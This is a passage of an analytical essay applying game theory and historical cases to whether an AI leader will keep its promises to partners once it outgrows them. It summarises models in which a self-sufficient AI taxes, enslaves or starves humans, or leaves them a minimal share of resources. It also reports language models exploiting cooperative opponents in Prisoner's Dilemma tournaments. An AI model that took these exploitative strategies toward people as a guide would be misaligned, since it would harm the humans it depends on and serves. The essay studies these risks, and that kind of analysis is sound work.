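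The threat of punishment has a poor record in such cases. In 1962, after Brazil nationalised a telephone company, the US Congress required the president to cut off aid to any government that took American property and failed to settle within six months. The United States used the law once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had taken over American companies' oil distribution facilities. With its aid already gone, Sri Lanka nationalised almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities. A partner that stops all its deliveries after one breach gives up its influence over what the leader does next.

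Governments later resumed seizing foreign investors' assets. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, a Bank of Canada paper, studies expropriations from 1990 to 2014. Where people saw the government as highly corrupt, it finds more expropriation when foreign investors had stronger protections, and it finds no such link elsewhere. The paper's explanation is that opaque contracts hide illicit deals. Bargains over AI are likely to be partly secret too, so generous terms on paper wouldn't prove to a partner that those terms will last.

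In Thomas and Worrall's model, a company decides every year how much to invest, and the host can either honour their agreement or grab that year's whole output. If it grabs the output, the company never comes back. The simplest agreement has constant investment and gives the host a constant share of the profits. For the host to keep to it, the company may have to invest well below the most profitable level, so that there is never too much to grab.

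They show that the two sides can do better by postponing the host's share. A host that cares only about the total value of its payments, and not their timing, accepts the delay. As the payments come nearer, the host has more to lose by breaking the agreement, so the company can safely invest more. Investment starts low and rises over time, in some cases to the efficient level, while the company's expected returns decline. Companies have done something like this. Planners in the chemical industry broke projects into more stages than the engineering required, so that they had something new to offer whenever the host pressed them.

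The model implies that the tempted party should be rewarded late, but AI bargains reward it early. The leader is the party that will be tempted, and it gets its chips or its rival's restraint straight away, while the partner waits. A partner can correct some of this by starting small and increasing its deliveries, as the companies did, but the increases must keep pace with the leader's progress in doing without the partner. If each unit the partner supplies loses 10 percent of its value to the leader every year, the partner must raise its deliveries by about 11 percent a year to keep *v* at 10, which means doubling them roughly every six and a half years.

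### Does a much more capable leader still gain from trade?

Economists' standard objection to the idea that a leader will stop needing anyone is *comparative advantage*, the principle that a party that is better at everything still gains by specialising in what it does best and buying the rest. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this to an AI that is better than humans at producing zinc. The AI gains more by using its processing power on problems that only it can solve and leaving the zinc to people. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people could keep well-paid jobs for the same reason.

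The argument is correct within its limits. Suppose the leader's machines are a hundred times as good as the partner's workers at research and ten times as good at making machine parts.

| Output per hour | Research | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's machines | 10 | 10 |
| Partner's workers | 0.1 | 1 |

The partner's workers make 10 parts in ten hours. The leader could make the same parts in one hour, but that hour would otherwise have produced 10 units of research. So the parts are worth 10 units of research to the leader, and if it has promised 6 in return, it gains 4. The partner gets 6 units instead of the 1 it could have produced itself. Since *v* is 10 and *c* is 6, as in the base case, the promise holds even though the partner is worse at everything.

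It holds because the leader's machine time is scarce. If the leader can expand, and an extra hour of machine time costs it only 5 units of research in chips, power and buildings, it can make the parts itself on the new capacity. *v* falls to 5, the right-hand side of the condition is 4.75, and the leader breaks its promise of 6. There are still gains from trade, because the leader would go on buying the parts for 4. Comparative advantage preserves the trade here but not the old terms. A partner that was counting on a promised share of the leader's gains gets an ordinary supplier's price instead, and that price falls each time capacity gets cheaper.

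Scarce energy is a bigger problem. Suppose energy limits the leader's machines, and the partner's people use as much of it during those ten hours of work as the machines would use in three. The leader could use that energy to produce 30 units of research, while the people using it produce parts worth 10. If both buy energy on the same market, the leader can outbid them, and their wages won't cover what it costs them to live. Smith acknowledges this exception, writing that if energy can be turned into computing, it might be profitable to starve people in order to make more AI. The same reasoning applies to land. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and Mohseni uses this as an example of what happens to a partner that has become dispensable.

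As long as the leader can't find another source, a partner that *owns* the energy and can defend it can sell it for up to 30 and has a stronger hold on the leader. Being able to defend it matters because the leader might take the energy instead of trading for it. The theory of comparative advantage leaves this out, since it takes each side's resources as given and only compares trading with staying apart. A state that controls its own territory is therefore much better placed than a firm whose workers live in the leader's country and pay its electricity prices.

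Several partners may also offer the same thing. If two states can each supply all the parts the leader needs for a price of 6, the leader can break its promise to one and buy from the other. Each state's *v* is then only the cost of switching, even though the parts are worth 10. Mohseni proves a version of this for groups of humans dealing with an AI. When identical groups can supply an input, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI depends on the input. Partners can avoid this by acting together.

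### Two models in which the stronger party is an AI

Thompson and Mohseni both model an AI that bargains with humanity on its own behalf. This section uses only the logic of their models, with the leader in the AI's place.

Thompson makes the optimistic case, starting with humans who can punish an AI for stealing and then weakening their position step by step. In the worst case, the AI is far too strong to punish and meets the humans only once, but it still cannot steal goods that nobody has produced yet. The humans produce just enough to live on, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It does so if β ≥ I/E, where E is its payoff from trading, I is its payoff from ignoring the humans, and β is its discount factor for goods that arrive later. At β = 0.95, a small gain from trade is enough, because the AI pays as long as ignoring the humans is worth no more than 95 percent of trading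 with them.

This reverses the order of payment, like the advice from Thomas and Worrall, and a partner could copy it by asking for money up front each year and relying less on later benefits. The partner can't get everything up front, because the leader can't hand over a share of profits it hasn't made or access to systems nobody has built. The threat also depends on the partner being able to hold back, and a leader with enough power over a population might be able to force it to produce. Thompson considers enslavement and concludes that a patient master would keep its slaves healthy and productive, but that falls short of keeping a promise to them.

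In the middle cases, a leader may look after its partner's economy and still not pay what it owes. Thompson argues that where humans have nowhere to flee, a patient AI will tax them instead of taking everything, like a ruler with a stake in the country's future. Suppose that taking everything brings the AI 10 once and then 1 a year, because people stop producing, while a tax brings 4 every year. The AI taxes if its discount factor is at least two thirds, but it never trades fairly, because taxing always brings in more.

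This all depends on E being greater than I. Thompson recognises this when he writes that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from humans. It would have equally little reason to trade with them, and if it left alone a partner still waiting for its share, it would be breaking its promise.

Mohseni puts a number on how far this can go. In his model the AI and humanity divide a stock of resources, and humans get a share *x*. If the AI leaves them enough to keep human labour and institutions going, it works at full productivity. Otherwise it produces only a fraction θ of that, where θ measures its independence. An AI that doesn't care about humans compares two outputs, writing κ for how much it can make from a unit of resources:

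- with human cooperation it gets κ(1 − x)
- without it, and keeping everything for itself, it gets κθ

The AI prefers the first option only if x, the share of resources left to humans, is less than 1 − θ, where θ is its degree of independence. Its capability, κ, does not affect this choice because greater capability raises both outputs equally. An AI that is 80 percent independent will leave humans at most a fifth of the resources, whether it is slightly better than people or a million times better.

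The same steps work for a leader that has promised its partner a share *x* of a constant yearly output. The partner's cooperation is worth a fraction 1 − θ of that output, so the leader keeps its promise if x ≤ δ(1 − θ). With δ at 0.95, a leader that is 80 percent independent would keep a promise of 19 percent but not one of 20 percent. It would keep a promise of 2 percent until it was almost 98 percent independent. The leader's lead over its rivals isn't in the formula, so to judge its position a partner needs to know how much the leader's output would fall if the partner left, not how the leader scores on benchmarks.

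These are also the most the stronger party will give. When Mohseni assumes the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, humans get only what it takes to keep them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is greater. That can be less than they had before the AI existed.

Mohseni explicitly assumes that independence rises with capability. If people keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do without them, θ might level off and a modest promise could last. The horses found no such tasks, but unlike people, they could not look for them.

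## Why trust can fail before the leader is independent

A leader that will need its partner for another five years still has a reason to keep this year's promises. But the partner may stop cooperating now because it can foresee that this reason will disappear in the fifth year. Game theorists use the term *backward unravelling* for cooperation that fails in the early rounds because everyone foresees that it will fail in the last one.

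### Working back from a known end

In the base case, a delivery is worth 10 to the leader, a payment costs it 6, and the discount factor is 0.95. Suppose both sides know that the leader will never need the partner again after period 5.

1. In period 5 the partner delivers first, and then the leader decides whether to pay. Paying would cost 6 and protect nothing, because no later delivery is coming. The leader keeps the 6.
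2. The partner knows this beforehand, so it delivers nothing in period 5.
3. In period 4 the leader would pay only to protect the period 5 delivery, and there isn't one. The right-hand side of the keeping condition is 0.95 × 0, so the leader doesn't pay.
4. The partner foresees this too and delivers nothing in period 4. The same steps wipe out periods 3, 2 and 1.

Five periods of cooperation would have been worth about 18 to the leader, but it gets nothing. It would commit to paying in period 5 if anyone could enforce the commitment. A longer relationship doesn't help if its length is known, since cooperation fails over fifty periods in the same way as over five.

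Trust can unravel even without a fixed end date. With the base numbers, the leader stops paying once the yearly risk of the relationship ending passes about 37 percent. Suppose the risk is 5 percent today, but both sides know it will be 40 percent from year 8 onwards. The leader won't pay in year 8, so the partner won't deliver that year. The leader then has nothing to protect by paying in year 7, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. Year 8 acts as the last period, even though the leader might still need its partner for some time afterward. By contrast, a steady risk of 30 percent would support the promise for as long as the relationship lasted. The promise also fails if both sides can foresee the value of the partner's deliveries falling below 6.3.

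### When the leader's strength is about to jump

Unravelling takes a chain of reasoning that real governments may not follow to the end, but the same failure can happen when the partner looks only one step ahead. A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain that both sides would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. The standard account is Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Because war is costly, some peaceful division of the disputed goods should always leave both sides better off than fighting would. Fearon argues that rational states fight anyway partly because they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, and partly because nobody can enforce the better bargain.

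He illustrates the second part with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repetition doesn't help, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the victim of the first betrayal would be dead and couldn't retaliate.

Fearon's more important case is a rising state that cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. The declining state may then attack while it still can because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Neither side conceals anything in this model, and each knows that the other would prefer to avoid the costs of war.

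In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might in principle have reassured them by promising not to press too hard in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a bolder policy whatever its general intentions. He claims only that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

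Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how much a rising side can credibly offer. Suppose two sides divide something worth 1 every year, so that at a discount factor of 0.95 all the years together are worth 20. The rising side can give up everything this year. For later years, it can promise only what would be left after it had taken as much as it could secure by fighting, because it would never settle for less than that. The most it can offer is therefore

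**1 + δ(B − M)**

where B is the value of all the years together (here 20) and M is what the rising side could secure by force from next year on. If the other side can get more than this by acting now, it will act.

Suppose a rising AI leader and a rival state divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and both value next year's benefit at 0.95 of this year's, so the total over time is worth 20. They are evenly matched today, but next year the leader would be certain to win a war. War would destroy 10 percent of the total, leaving 18. If the rival fights today, it has an even chance of winning that 18, which is worth 9. If it waits, the leader could secure 18 for itself next year, leaving the rival at most 2. The most the leader can credibly offer today is therefore all of this year's benefit plus the discounted value of that 2, which is 1 + 0.95 × 2, or 2.9. The rival attacks, although an even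 split for ever would have given each side 10.

If the leader's chance of winning instead rises by 5 percentage points a year, the leader could secure only 9.9 by fighting next year, so its best credible offer today is about 10.6. The rival accepts. With these numbers, the bargain breaks down only if the leader's chance of winning jumps by about 14 points in a single year. Powell finds that, in general, large and rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to fail. He shows that the same condition accounts for preventive wars, wars that start because striking first is an advantage, and fights over territory that is itself a source of strength.

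The promise still fails if the leader progresses more slowly. After ten years of gaining 5 points a year, the leader is certain to win any war, and the rival is left with the tenth of the annual total that the leader gives up to avoid fighting. The rival loses most of its share even though attacking was never worthwhile for it.

The same calculation applies to parties without armies. Powell's condition covers any costly step by which one side can lock in a share before its position weakens, and his examples include coups and laws that politicians write to bind their successors. A chip manufacturer that could secure something worth 5 by switching to the leader's main competitor today would turn down a credible offer of 2.9 for the same reason that the rival attacks.

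A partner's own contribution can also cause the shift in power. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the advantage to demand more, and the Winter War followed. A partner that supplies an AI leader with chips or technical know-how faces the same problem, because what it hands over makes the leader's next demand harder to refuse.

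The way concessions are made matters. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, the weaker side gives up territory piece by piece and the two states never fight, provided that each concession shifts the balance of power only a little. The weaker side is always indifferent between fighting and yielding the next piece. Bargaining can break down if one concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance sharply. Powell shows that if war destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake, the shift has to be fairly large, at least 11 percentage points when that fraction is a tenth. Yearly batches of chips are more like ordinary territory, while the complete design of a chip factory, or a decision to close down a rival AI programme for good, is more like the mountain pass.

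### What a partner may do in anticipation

The simplest response is for the partner to demand payment in advance. With the base numbers and a known end after period 5, the leader would gain by paying 6 before delivery even in the last period, because it gets something worth 10. The unravelling stops because the leader has no promise left to break. The partner is now tempted to keep the 6 without delivering, but this is a smaller problem because the leader is about to become much stronger and can punish cheating, while the partner will soon be unable to punish the leader. If one side must trust the other, it is safer for the side that is gaining strength to pay first.

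The leader can't hand over future profits or systems it hasn't built, so a partner that insists on advance payment must either accept much less than it was promised or refuse to cooperate.

A partner whose contribution was restraint can withhold it by racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that the winner gets a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. A rival that held them would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The leader can avoid this danger only if the rival doesn't grasp what is at stake, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can win the race itself.

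Some researchers call an AI race between states a *trust dilemma*. Unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint to everything else, and races only if it expects the other to race. This is more hopeful, because reliable inspection would be enough to sustain restraint without punishment. But a state that prefers winning to mutual restraint is back in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a state that promised to share its winnings could easily have that preference.

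Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) first models the United States and China as players in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation would bring the most growth but both sides sabotage each other. Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Repeated play can support cooperation in Axelrod's games, but future dealings do not automatically do so, because they also give each side longer to enjoy an advantage over the other. Conditions for cooperation appear in Root's model only after he adds dangers that both sides share and that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

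### Would anyone really attack?

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Delaney thinks it more than 50 percent likely that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which other states could no longer punish it for breaking treaties. If the leader could guarantee to share the resulting abundance and not to trample other countries, its rival would find this far more attractive than risking a nuclear war. He stresses that war becomes thinkable only because nobody can give that guarantee, since the rival doesn't object to the superintelligence itself.

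A commenter who had spent some time on the same question disagreed about the first step. He was convinced that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 percent, mainly because nuclear states could still strike back. He also expected governments to be sceptical of the idea, and so to think a rival's progress came nowhere near justifying a strike. A second commenter expected superintelligence to look mostly like a benign commercial product, with military uses that arrive gradually and are invisible at first. Both numbers are personal judgments. The second commenter's point may matter more than either, because a rival that doesn't notice its position getting worse won't attack or bargain.

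Powell's condition shows how much depends on the cost of war. Suppose again that the leader will be certain to win from next year on. If the rival waits, it can get at most everything this year and, in each later year, the fraction that a war would have destroyed.

| Rival's chance of winning a war today | Rival gains by attacking if war would destroy less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% of everything |
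| 30% | 20% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 10% | 5% |

A nuclear war would destroy far more than any of these shares, so a rival that expected its attack to lead to one would do better to wait, even if it knew that waiting meant defeat. Small partners, which are in the bottom rows or below them, have hardly any chance of winning, so they would not fight however badly they expected the leader to treat them later. The danger comes from near-equals that think an attack can stay limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might hope to contain a strike on data centres or chip factories, especially one that used conventional weapons or cyberattacks.

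Another weakness of a limited strike is that the leader may be able to recover from it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual theory doesn't specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. In Powell's example, war resolves it by settling everything for good, but destroying a data centre doesn't do that if the leader can rebuild it. In the example above, a rival that delays the leader's jump by a year keeps half of that year's total instead of a tenth, a gain of about 0.4 of a year's total. The rival would have to strike again each time the leader recovered, and its losses from each strike, including those from retaliation, would have to stay below that gain.

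Some analysts expect the threat of sabotage to keep the leader from becoming independent. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks their argument, known as *mutual assured AI malfunction*, into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will therefore sabotage the American project, and the United States, expecting this, will back down instead of risking a world war. If all three hold, partners keep their leverage. But each claim depends on the one before it, so the argument can be unlikely to hold even if each step is likely. If each claim were 70 percent likely, given the ones before, all three would hold about a third of the time.

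RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework of variables that affect the pressure to attack and applies it to three scenarios. The analysis suggests that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) than to prevent one.

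In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks the rising one, which here would mean that the partner attacks the leader. The second finding points to a likelier scenario, in which the leader attacks somebody close to catching up. A partner that doubts the leader's promise and quietly starts its own AI programme as insurance might therefore provoke an attack that it would have avoided by trusting the leader and waiting. Such insurance is safe only if the partner can get it without looking like a competitor.

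Fearon himself is not very worried about war over AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, he argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other after AGI, so new wealth or weapons wouldn't let one control another. In terms of his own theory, the shift in power would be too small to matter. He thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely even from leaders who believed their prospects had improved, and he worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis.

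In the same collection Karl Mueller, also at RAND, argues that beliefs matter more than facts here, because a leader convinced that a rival is about to become unbeatable may attack whether or not this is true. But he also points out that China might have no interest in attacking the American lead, and might prefer to follow closely and copy. Covering RAND's study of preventive attack, the newsletter Import AI noted that if war becomes more likely when governments believe in powerful AI, then informing them about it carries a risk. The obvious reply is that keeping governments in the dark would be crazy, but the newsletter does not treat this as conclusive.

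Information can also weaken trust in promises. In Powell's account, Britain and France made a series of concessions before the Second World War while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler. Britain fought once it was confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. A partner may likewise become less willing to deal with an AI leader if it learns that the leader will soon be strong and doesn't mean to share.

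### Why a known end need not undo everything

The unravelling argument assumes that both sides know when the relationship will stop mattering, are sure the leader is calculating, and have only one way to behave in the last period. Theorists have relaxed each assumption.

The base promise survives a constant 10 percent yearly risk of the leader becoming independent. This is because there is no year by which the leader is certain to be independent, so there is no last period from which to reason backwards. If the leader might become independent at any time but will definitely be so by year 5, the backward argument still applies, starting from year 5.

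AI partners are probably uncertain about when the leader will outgrow them. Even within the RAND collection, Miles Brundage forecasts AI capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, while Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and allows for more than a few years after that before economies and armed forces widely adopt it. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. She may be right about miscalculation, but the ambiguity is useful for promises. If both sides could measure progress well enough to agree on the year the leader would outgrow its partner, the bargain would have a fixed end, which would make it unravel.

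*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, examines the second assumption. (David Kreps, an economist, is not the Kreps of the RAND collection.) They allow a small chance that one of the players simply plays tit for tat, which again gives a calculating player a reason to imitate that type. They prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate most of the time, even though both know when it will end.

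The same thing happens in the simpler bargain between a leader and a partner. Suppose a delivery costs the partner 3 and the partner values the payment at 6, so it delivers if it thinks the chance of payment is at least one half. With some probability the leader is honest and always pays. Otherwise it is calculating and has the base numbers.

1. In period 5 a calculating leader doesn't pay. The partner delivers only if it thinks the leader is at least 50 percent likely to be honest.
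2. In period 4 a calculating leader would happily pay 6 to secure the last delivery, which is worth 9.5 to it. But if it always paid, the payment would tell the partner nothing. So in equilibrium it pays only some of the time.
3. Say the partner starts period 4 thinking that honesty is 25 percent likely. If a calculating leader pays a third of the time, the overall chance of payment is 25 percent plus a third of 75 percent, which is one half. The partner is just willing to deliver. If it is then paid, it concludes that honesty is now 50 percent likely, which is just enough for period 5.
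4. Each earlier period halves the requirement again, to 12.5 percent in period 3, about 6 percent in period 2 and about 3 percent in period 1.

A partner that gives the leader only a 3 percent chance of being honest can still reasonably enter the relationship. If it thinks honesty is 10 percent likely, even a calculating leader is certain to keep its promises until four periods remain, when it may first break one. This is true whether the relationship lasts five periods or fifty.

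This helps during the years of cooperation but gives the partner little assurance about the promise that comes due afterwards. A partner that started with a low opinion of the leader and has received every payment will trust it more by the last period, because a calculating leader would often have missed a payment by then. But the partner still sees exactly a 50 percent chance that the leader will keep its later promises.

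The leader would also have to stay honest after it no longer needs the partner, and by then the people who made the promise may not be in charge.

In *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985), Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna relaxed the third assumption. Unravelling starts because the last period has only one possible outcome. If it has more than one, and each is self-enforcing once both sides expect it, the better one can reward earlier good conduct. They showed that in a long enough game of this kind, under fairly general conditions, the players can come close to any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

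Suppose that in period 5 the leader and partner must also settle on a common technical standard, and each will use whichever one it expects the other to use. The first standard is worth 8 to the leader and the second is worth 1. The partner announces that it will use the first if the leader has paid throughout and the second if it hasn't. In period 4, paying 6 now secures the leader an extra 7 one period later, worth 6.65 today, so it pays. It also pays in earlier periods, when it has even more to lose by defaulting, so the partner delivers in every period except the fifth.

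The gap between the two standards must still be worth at least 6.3 to the leader when it no longer needs the partner's deliveries. If the leader could impose its own standard, it would have only one way to play the last period, and unravelling would return. This reply helps partners that have several separate things to offer, some of which will still matter when the main one doesn't.

### How people play when the end is in sight

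Laboratory experiments can test the unravelling argument directly, because the experimenter controls the end date. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had 35 people each play 25 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every match lasting exactly ten rounds. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected, although backward reasoning implies defection from the first round. Over the later matches, they began to defect earlier. Selten and Stoecker explained this as learning, since a player whose opponent had defected first tended to plan an earlier defection in the next match.

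In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Pedro Dal Bó compared matches with random endings to matches with known endings. In the random matches, each round had a fixed chance of being followed by another. People cooperated in about 9 percent of choices when that chance was zero, 27 percent when it was one half and 38 percent when it was three quarters. The matches with known endings lasted one, two or four rounds, the same as the average lengths of the random matches. People cooperated less in these than in random matches of the same average length, so the difference comes from uncertainty about when the match will end.

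These figures support the theory's predicted direction more than its optimism about how much people will cooperate. A three-quarters chance of continuing was enough to make full cooperation an equilibrium, but people defected most of the time. If a partner finds that the keeping condition holds, it has learned only that the leader could profitably keep its promise, so it should still leave a wide margin.

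*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), by Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel, is the most thorough study of cooperation when players know which round will be the last. Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether people cooperate less as they gain experience, so the paper pools data from five of them and adds a new one. In the new experiment, people played many matches in a row, each lasting four or eight rounds, with a stronger or weaker temptation to defect. How much they cooperated at first depended heavily on these settings, which should make no difference if players reason backward from the last round. In every setting, though, players came to use the same kind of strategy, cooperating up to some chosen round as long as the other player did, and the first defection moved earlier with experience.

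Cooperation does unravel, but it can take a very large number of matches for the unravelling to reach the opening rounds. When Embrey and colleagues used a learning model to simulate play far beyond the length of their experiment, they found forces that slow it further. In long matches with a weak temptation to defect, cooperation in the early rounds held up well.

These experiments suggest a different danger for AI bargains than the theory does. The players learned to defect early by going through dozens of endings, each with a new opponent, but a leader and its partners will go through only one. If they behave like players in their first few matches, the partner will cooperate until the leader breaks its promise near the end, when the partner has delivered almost everything. Governments may reason further ahead than the students in these experiments, since they employ people to do so, and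 the partner would then become cautious sooner.

### Language models facing the same choice

Researchers have begun to test language models in similar games. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another and classic strategies such as tit for tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round from 10 to 75 percent. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperation can be worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least one half, so defection is the better choice at 75 percent.

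Google's Gemini models adjusted to the risk of a match ending, exploited cooperative opponents, and defected almost all the time when matches were likely to be very short. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even then, and did badly against hostile opponents as a result. Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to return to cooperation after an opponent had exploited it. Payne and Alloui-Cros also collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of the models' moves, many of which discussed how long the match was likely to last.

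The leader in an AI bargain is an organisation run by people, so these results apply to it only if its officials take advice from such systems. It would then matter that two models given the same risk of the game ending can recommend opposite things. But the results are weak evidence of the advice a model would give on a treaty, because the Prisoner's Dilemma surely appeared many times in the models' training data, the points they played for had no value to them, and all of the models have since been replaced.

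Low stakes are the obvious weakness of the human experiments too. A student who trusts the wrong opponent loses a few dollars and meets someone new in the next match, while a state that trusts the wrong leader could lose its independence. Larger stakes increase both the temptation to cheat and the losses from distrust, so it isn't clear whether they would make people cooperate more or less. The experiments are most reliable as comparisons, which show that the same people, playing for the same money, cooperate more when they don't know when the game will end.

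These experiments also leave out the feature that matters most in the AI case: one side grows stronger until it no longer needs the other. In all of them, the match ends for both players at once, and neither grows stronger while it lasts. An experimenter could easily change this by giving one player a rising income that it keeps whatever the other does, and telling both players about it. The experimenter could then see when the weaker player stops cooperating, and whether it stops before or after the stronger one.

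## Whether onlookers can still enforce the promise

Suppose the leader needs nothing more from its partner, so *v* is 0, but other parties might still punish it for breaking its word. The condition for keeping the promise becomes c ≤ δ(1 − h)w, where *h* is now the chance that the leader outgrows the onlookers. With the base numbers, the onlookers must withhold at least about 6.3 a year to enforce the promise, or 7.0 if there is a 10 percent chance each year that the leader outgrows them too.

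Many small reactions could together be enough to enforce the promise. Suppose twenty states each sell the leader something worth 1 a year. If all of them stop selling after a breach, *w* is 20 and the promise is safe. But if only half hear about the breach, and 60 percent of those stop selling, *w* is 6 and the promise fails. Onlookers have to learn of the breach, care enough to act, and still have something the leader would miss.

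### How a group of traders punished cheats

The best-known case of group enforcement is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports. An agent could run off with the goods or understate the sale price, and the merchant was too far away to check. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that agents stayed honest because the whole community would stop dealing with anyone who cheated.

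*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) describes Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a fellow trader's money. Merchants with no part in the dispute broke off relations with him, and he complained in a letter that nobody in the region would go into partnership with him. According to the historian Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

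It isn't obvious why a merchant with no quarrel of his own would turn away a capable agent. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants*, sets out the answer in Greif's model:

1. A merchant keeps an agent honest by paying him enough that he would rather keep the job than cheat.
2. Agents sometimes lose their jobs through no fault of their own. One with a good name will find another job, but a known cheat won't.
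3. A good name is therefore worth something to an honest agent, and a known cheat has already lost his. The cheat needs a higher wage to stay honest.
4. Every merchant saves money by hiring somebody else, so the boycott holds even if nobody cares about the victim.

Suppose an agent would gain 10 at once by cheating and earns nothing when out of work. Each period he has a one in ten chance of losing his job for reasons unrelated to his conduct. An honest agent who loses his job has an even chance each period of finding another, while a known cheat has none. At a discount factor of 0.95, a merchant must pay an honest agent about 0.55 a period to keep him from cheating, and a known cheat 1.45.

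This works only if honest agents are waiting to be hired, and the model assumes more agents than merchants. But an onlooker that breaks with an AI leader may find nobody else selling anything as good.

Harbord adds that the boycott unravels if changing agents costs the merchants anything, unless every merchant can see what every agent does. He thinks changing agents was costly and that merchants could not see how other people's agents behaved. In his version, which he draws from Greif's own reports, the traders shunned a cheat only until he had compensated his victim. This costs the onlookers less than a permanent boycott and gives the offender a reason to settle, but it also tempts people to make false accusations in the hope of compensation. The Maghribis let anyone cheat a merchant accused of cheating, which Harbord suggests may have deterred false accusations.

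Historians dispute whether the community punished cheats at all. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, say that no example shows a closed coalition of this kind, and that the traders used courts much as European merchants did. Greif replies that the "court" in Abūn's letter was a hall where people gathered, and that he never denied the traders used courts. He says courts also helped the boycott by making cheating public and helping to define it. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. If they are right, a cheat would have lost only that web's business, which would make *w* smaller.

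### Other states

A government that hears of a broken promise may stop believing the leader but keep trading with it. An experiment by the political scientist Makito Takei, *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025), separates these two responses. Takei asked 1,515 American adults to read about a future military build-up by either China or Japan. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

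For China, learning of the earlier commitment lowered belief by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who thought they would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by 0.16 points, and the 5-percentage-point drop in the share of believers was not statistically significant. The build-up was the same in both versions, so the difference between them comes from the broken commitment rather than the aggression itself.

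But when Takei asked whether respondents wanted to work with the Chinese or Japanese government, the broken commitment made no significant difference, even though it lowered their trust. In the keeping condition, *w* includes only what onlookers withhold, so lost trust adds nothing to it if they keep trading. The respondents were members of the public reacting to a rather vague breach in a story, and a government with more at stake might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to treat bad publicity as a penalty in itself.

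The gap between China and Japan raises another difficulty. A leader's rivals are likely to judge a breach most harshly, but they probably already supply the leader with the least. Its allies supply more and are more inclined to excuse a breach. Onlookers who hold similar promises from the leader have the strongest selfish reason to react, since the leader could break its promise to them next. In Cole and Kehoe's example, distrust spreads from a government's lenders to its workers in this way. But the leader may have stopped needing these other partners at about the same time as it stopped needing the one it betrayed.

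If the twenty states would lose business by boycotting the leader, it can also offer them better terms to keep dealing with it. The leader gains from breaking its promise if it can win them all back for less than about 0.3 a year each, even though each could have withheld something worth 1. So *w* is limited by the cost of changing the onlookers' minds, and a leader growing rich on AI could offer a great deal.

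### Rival developers close behind

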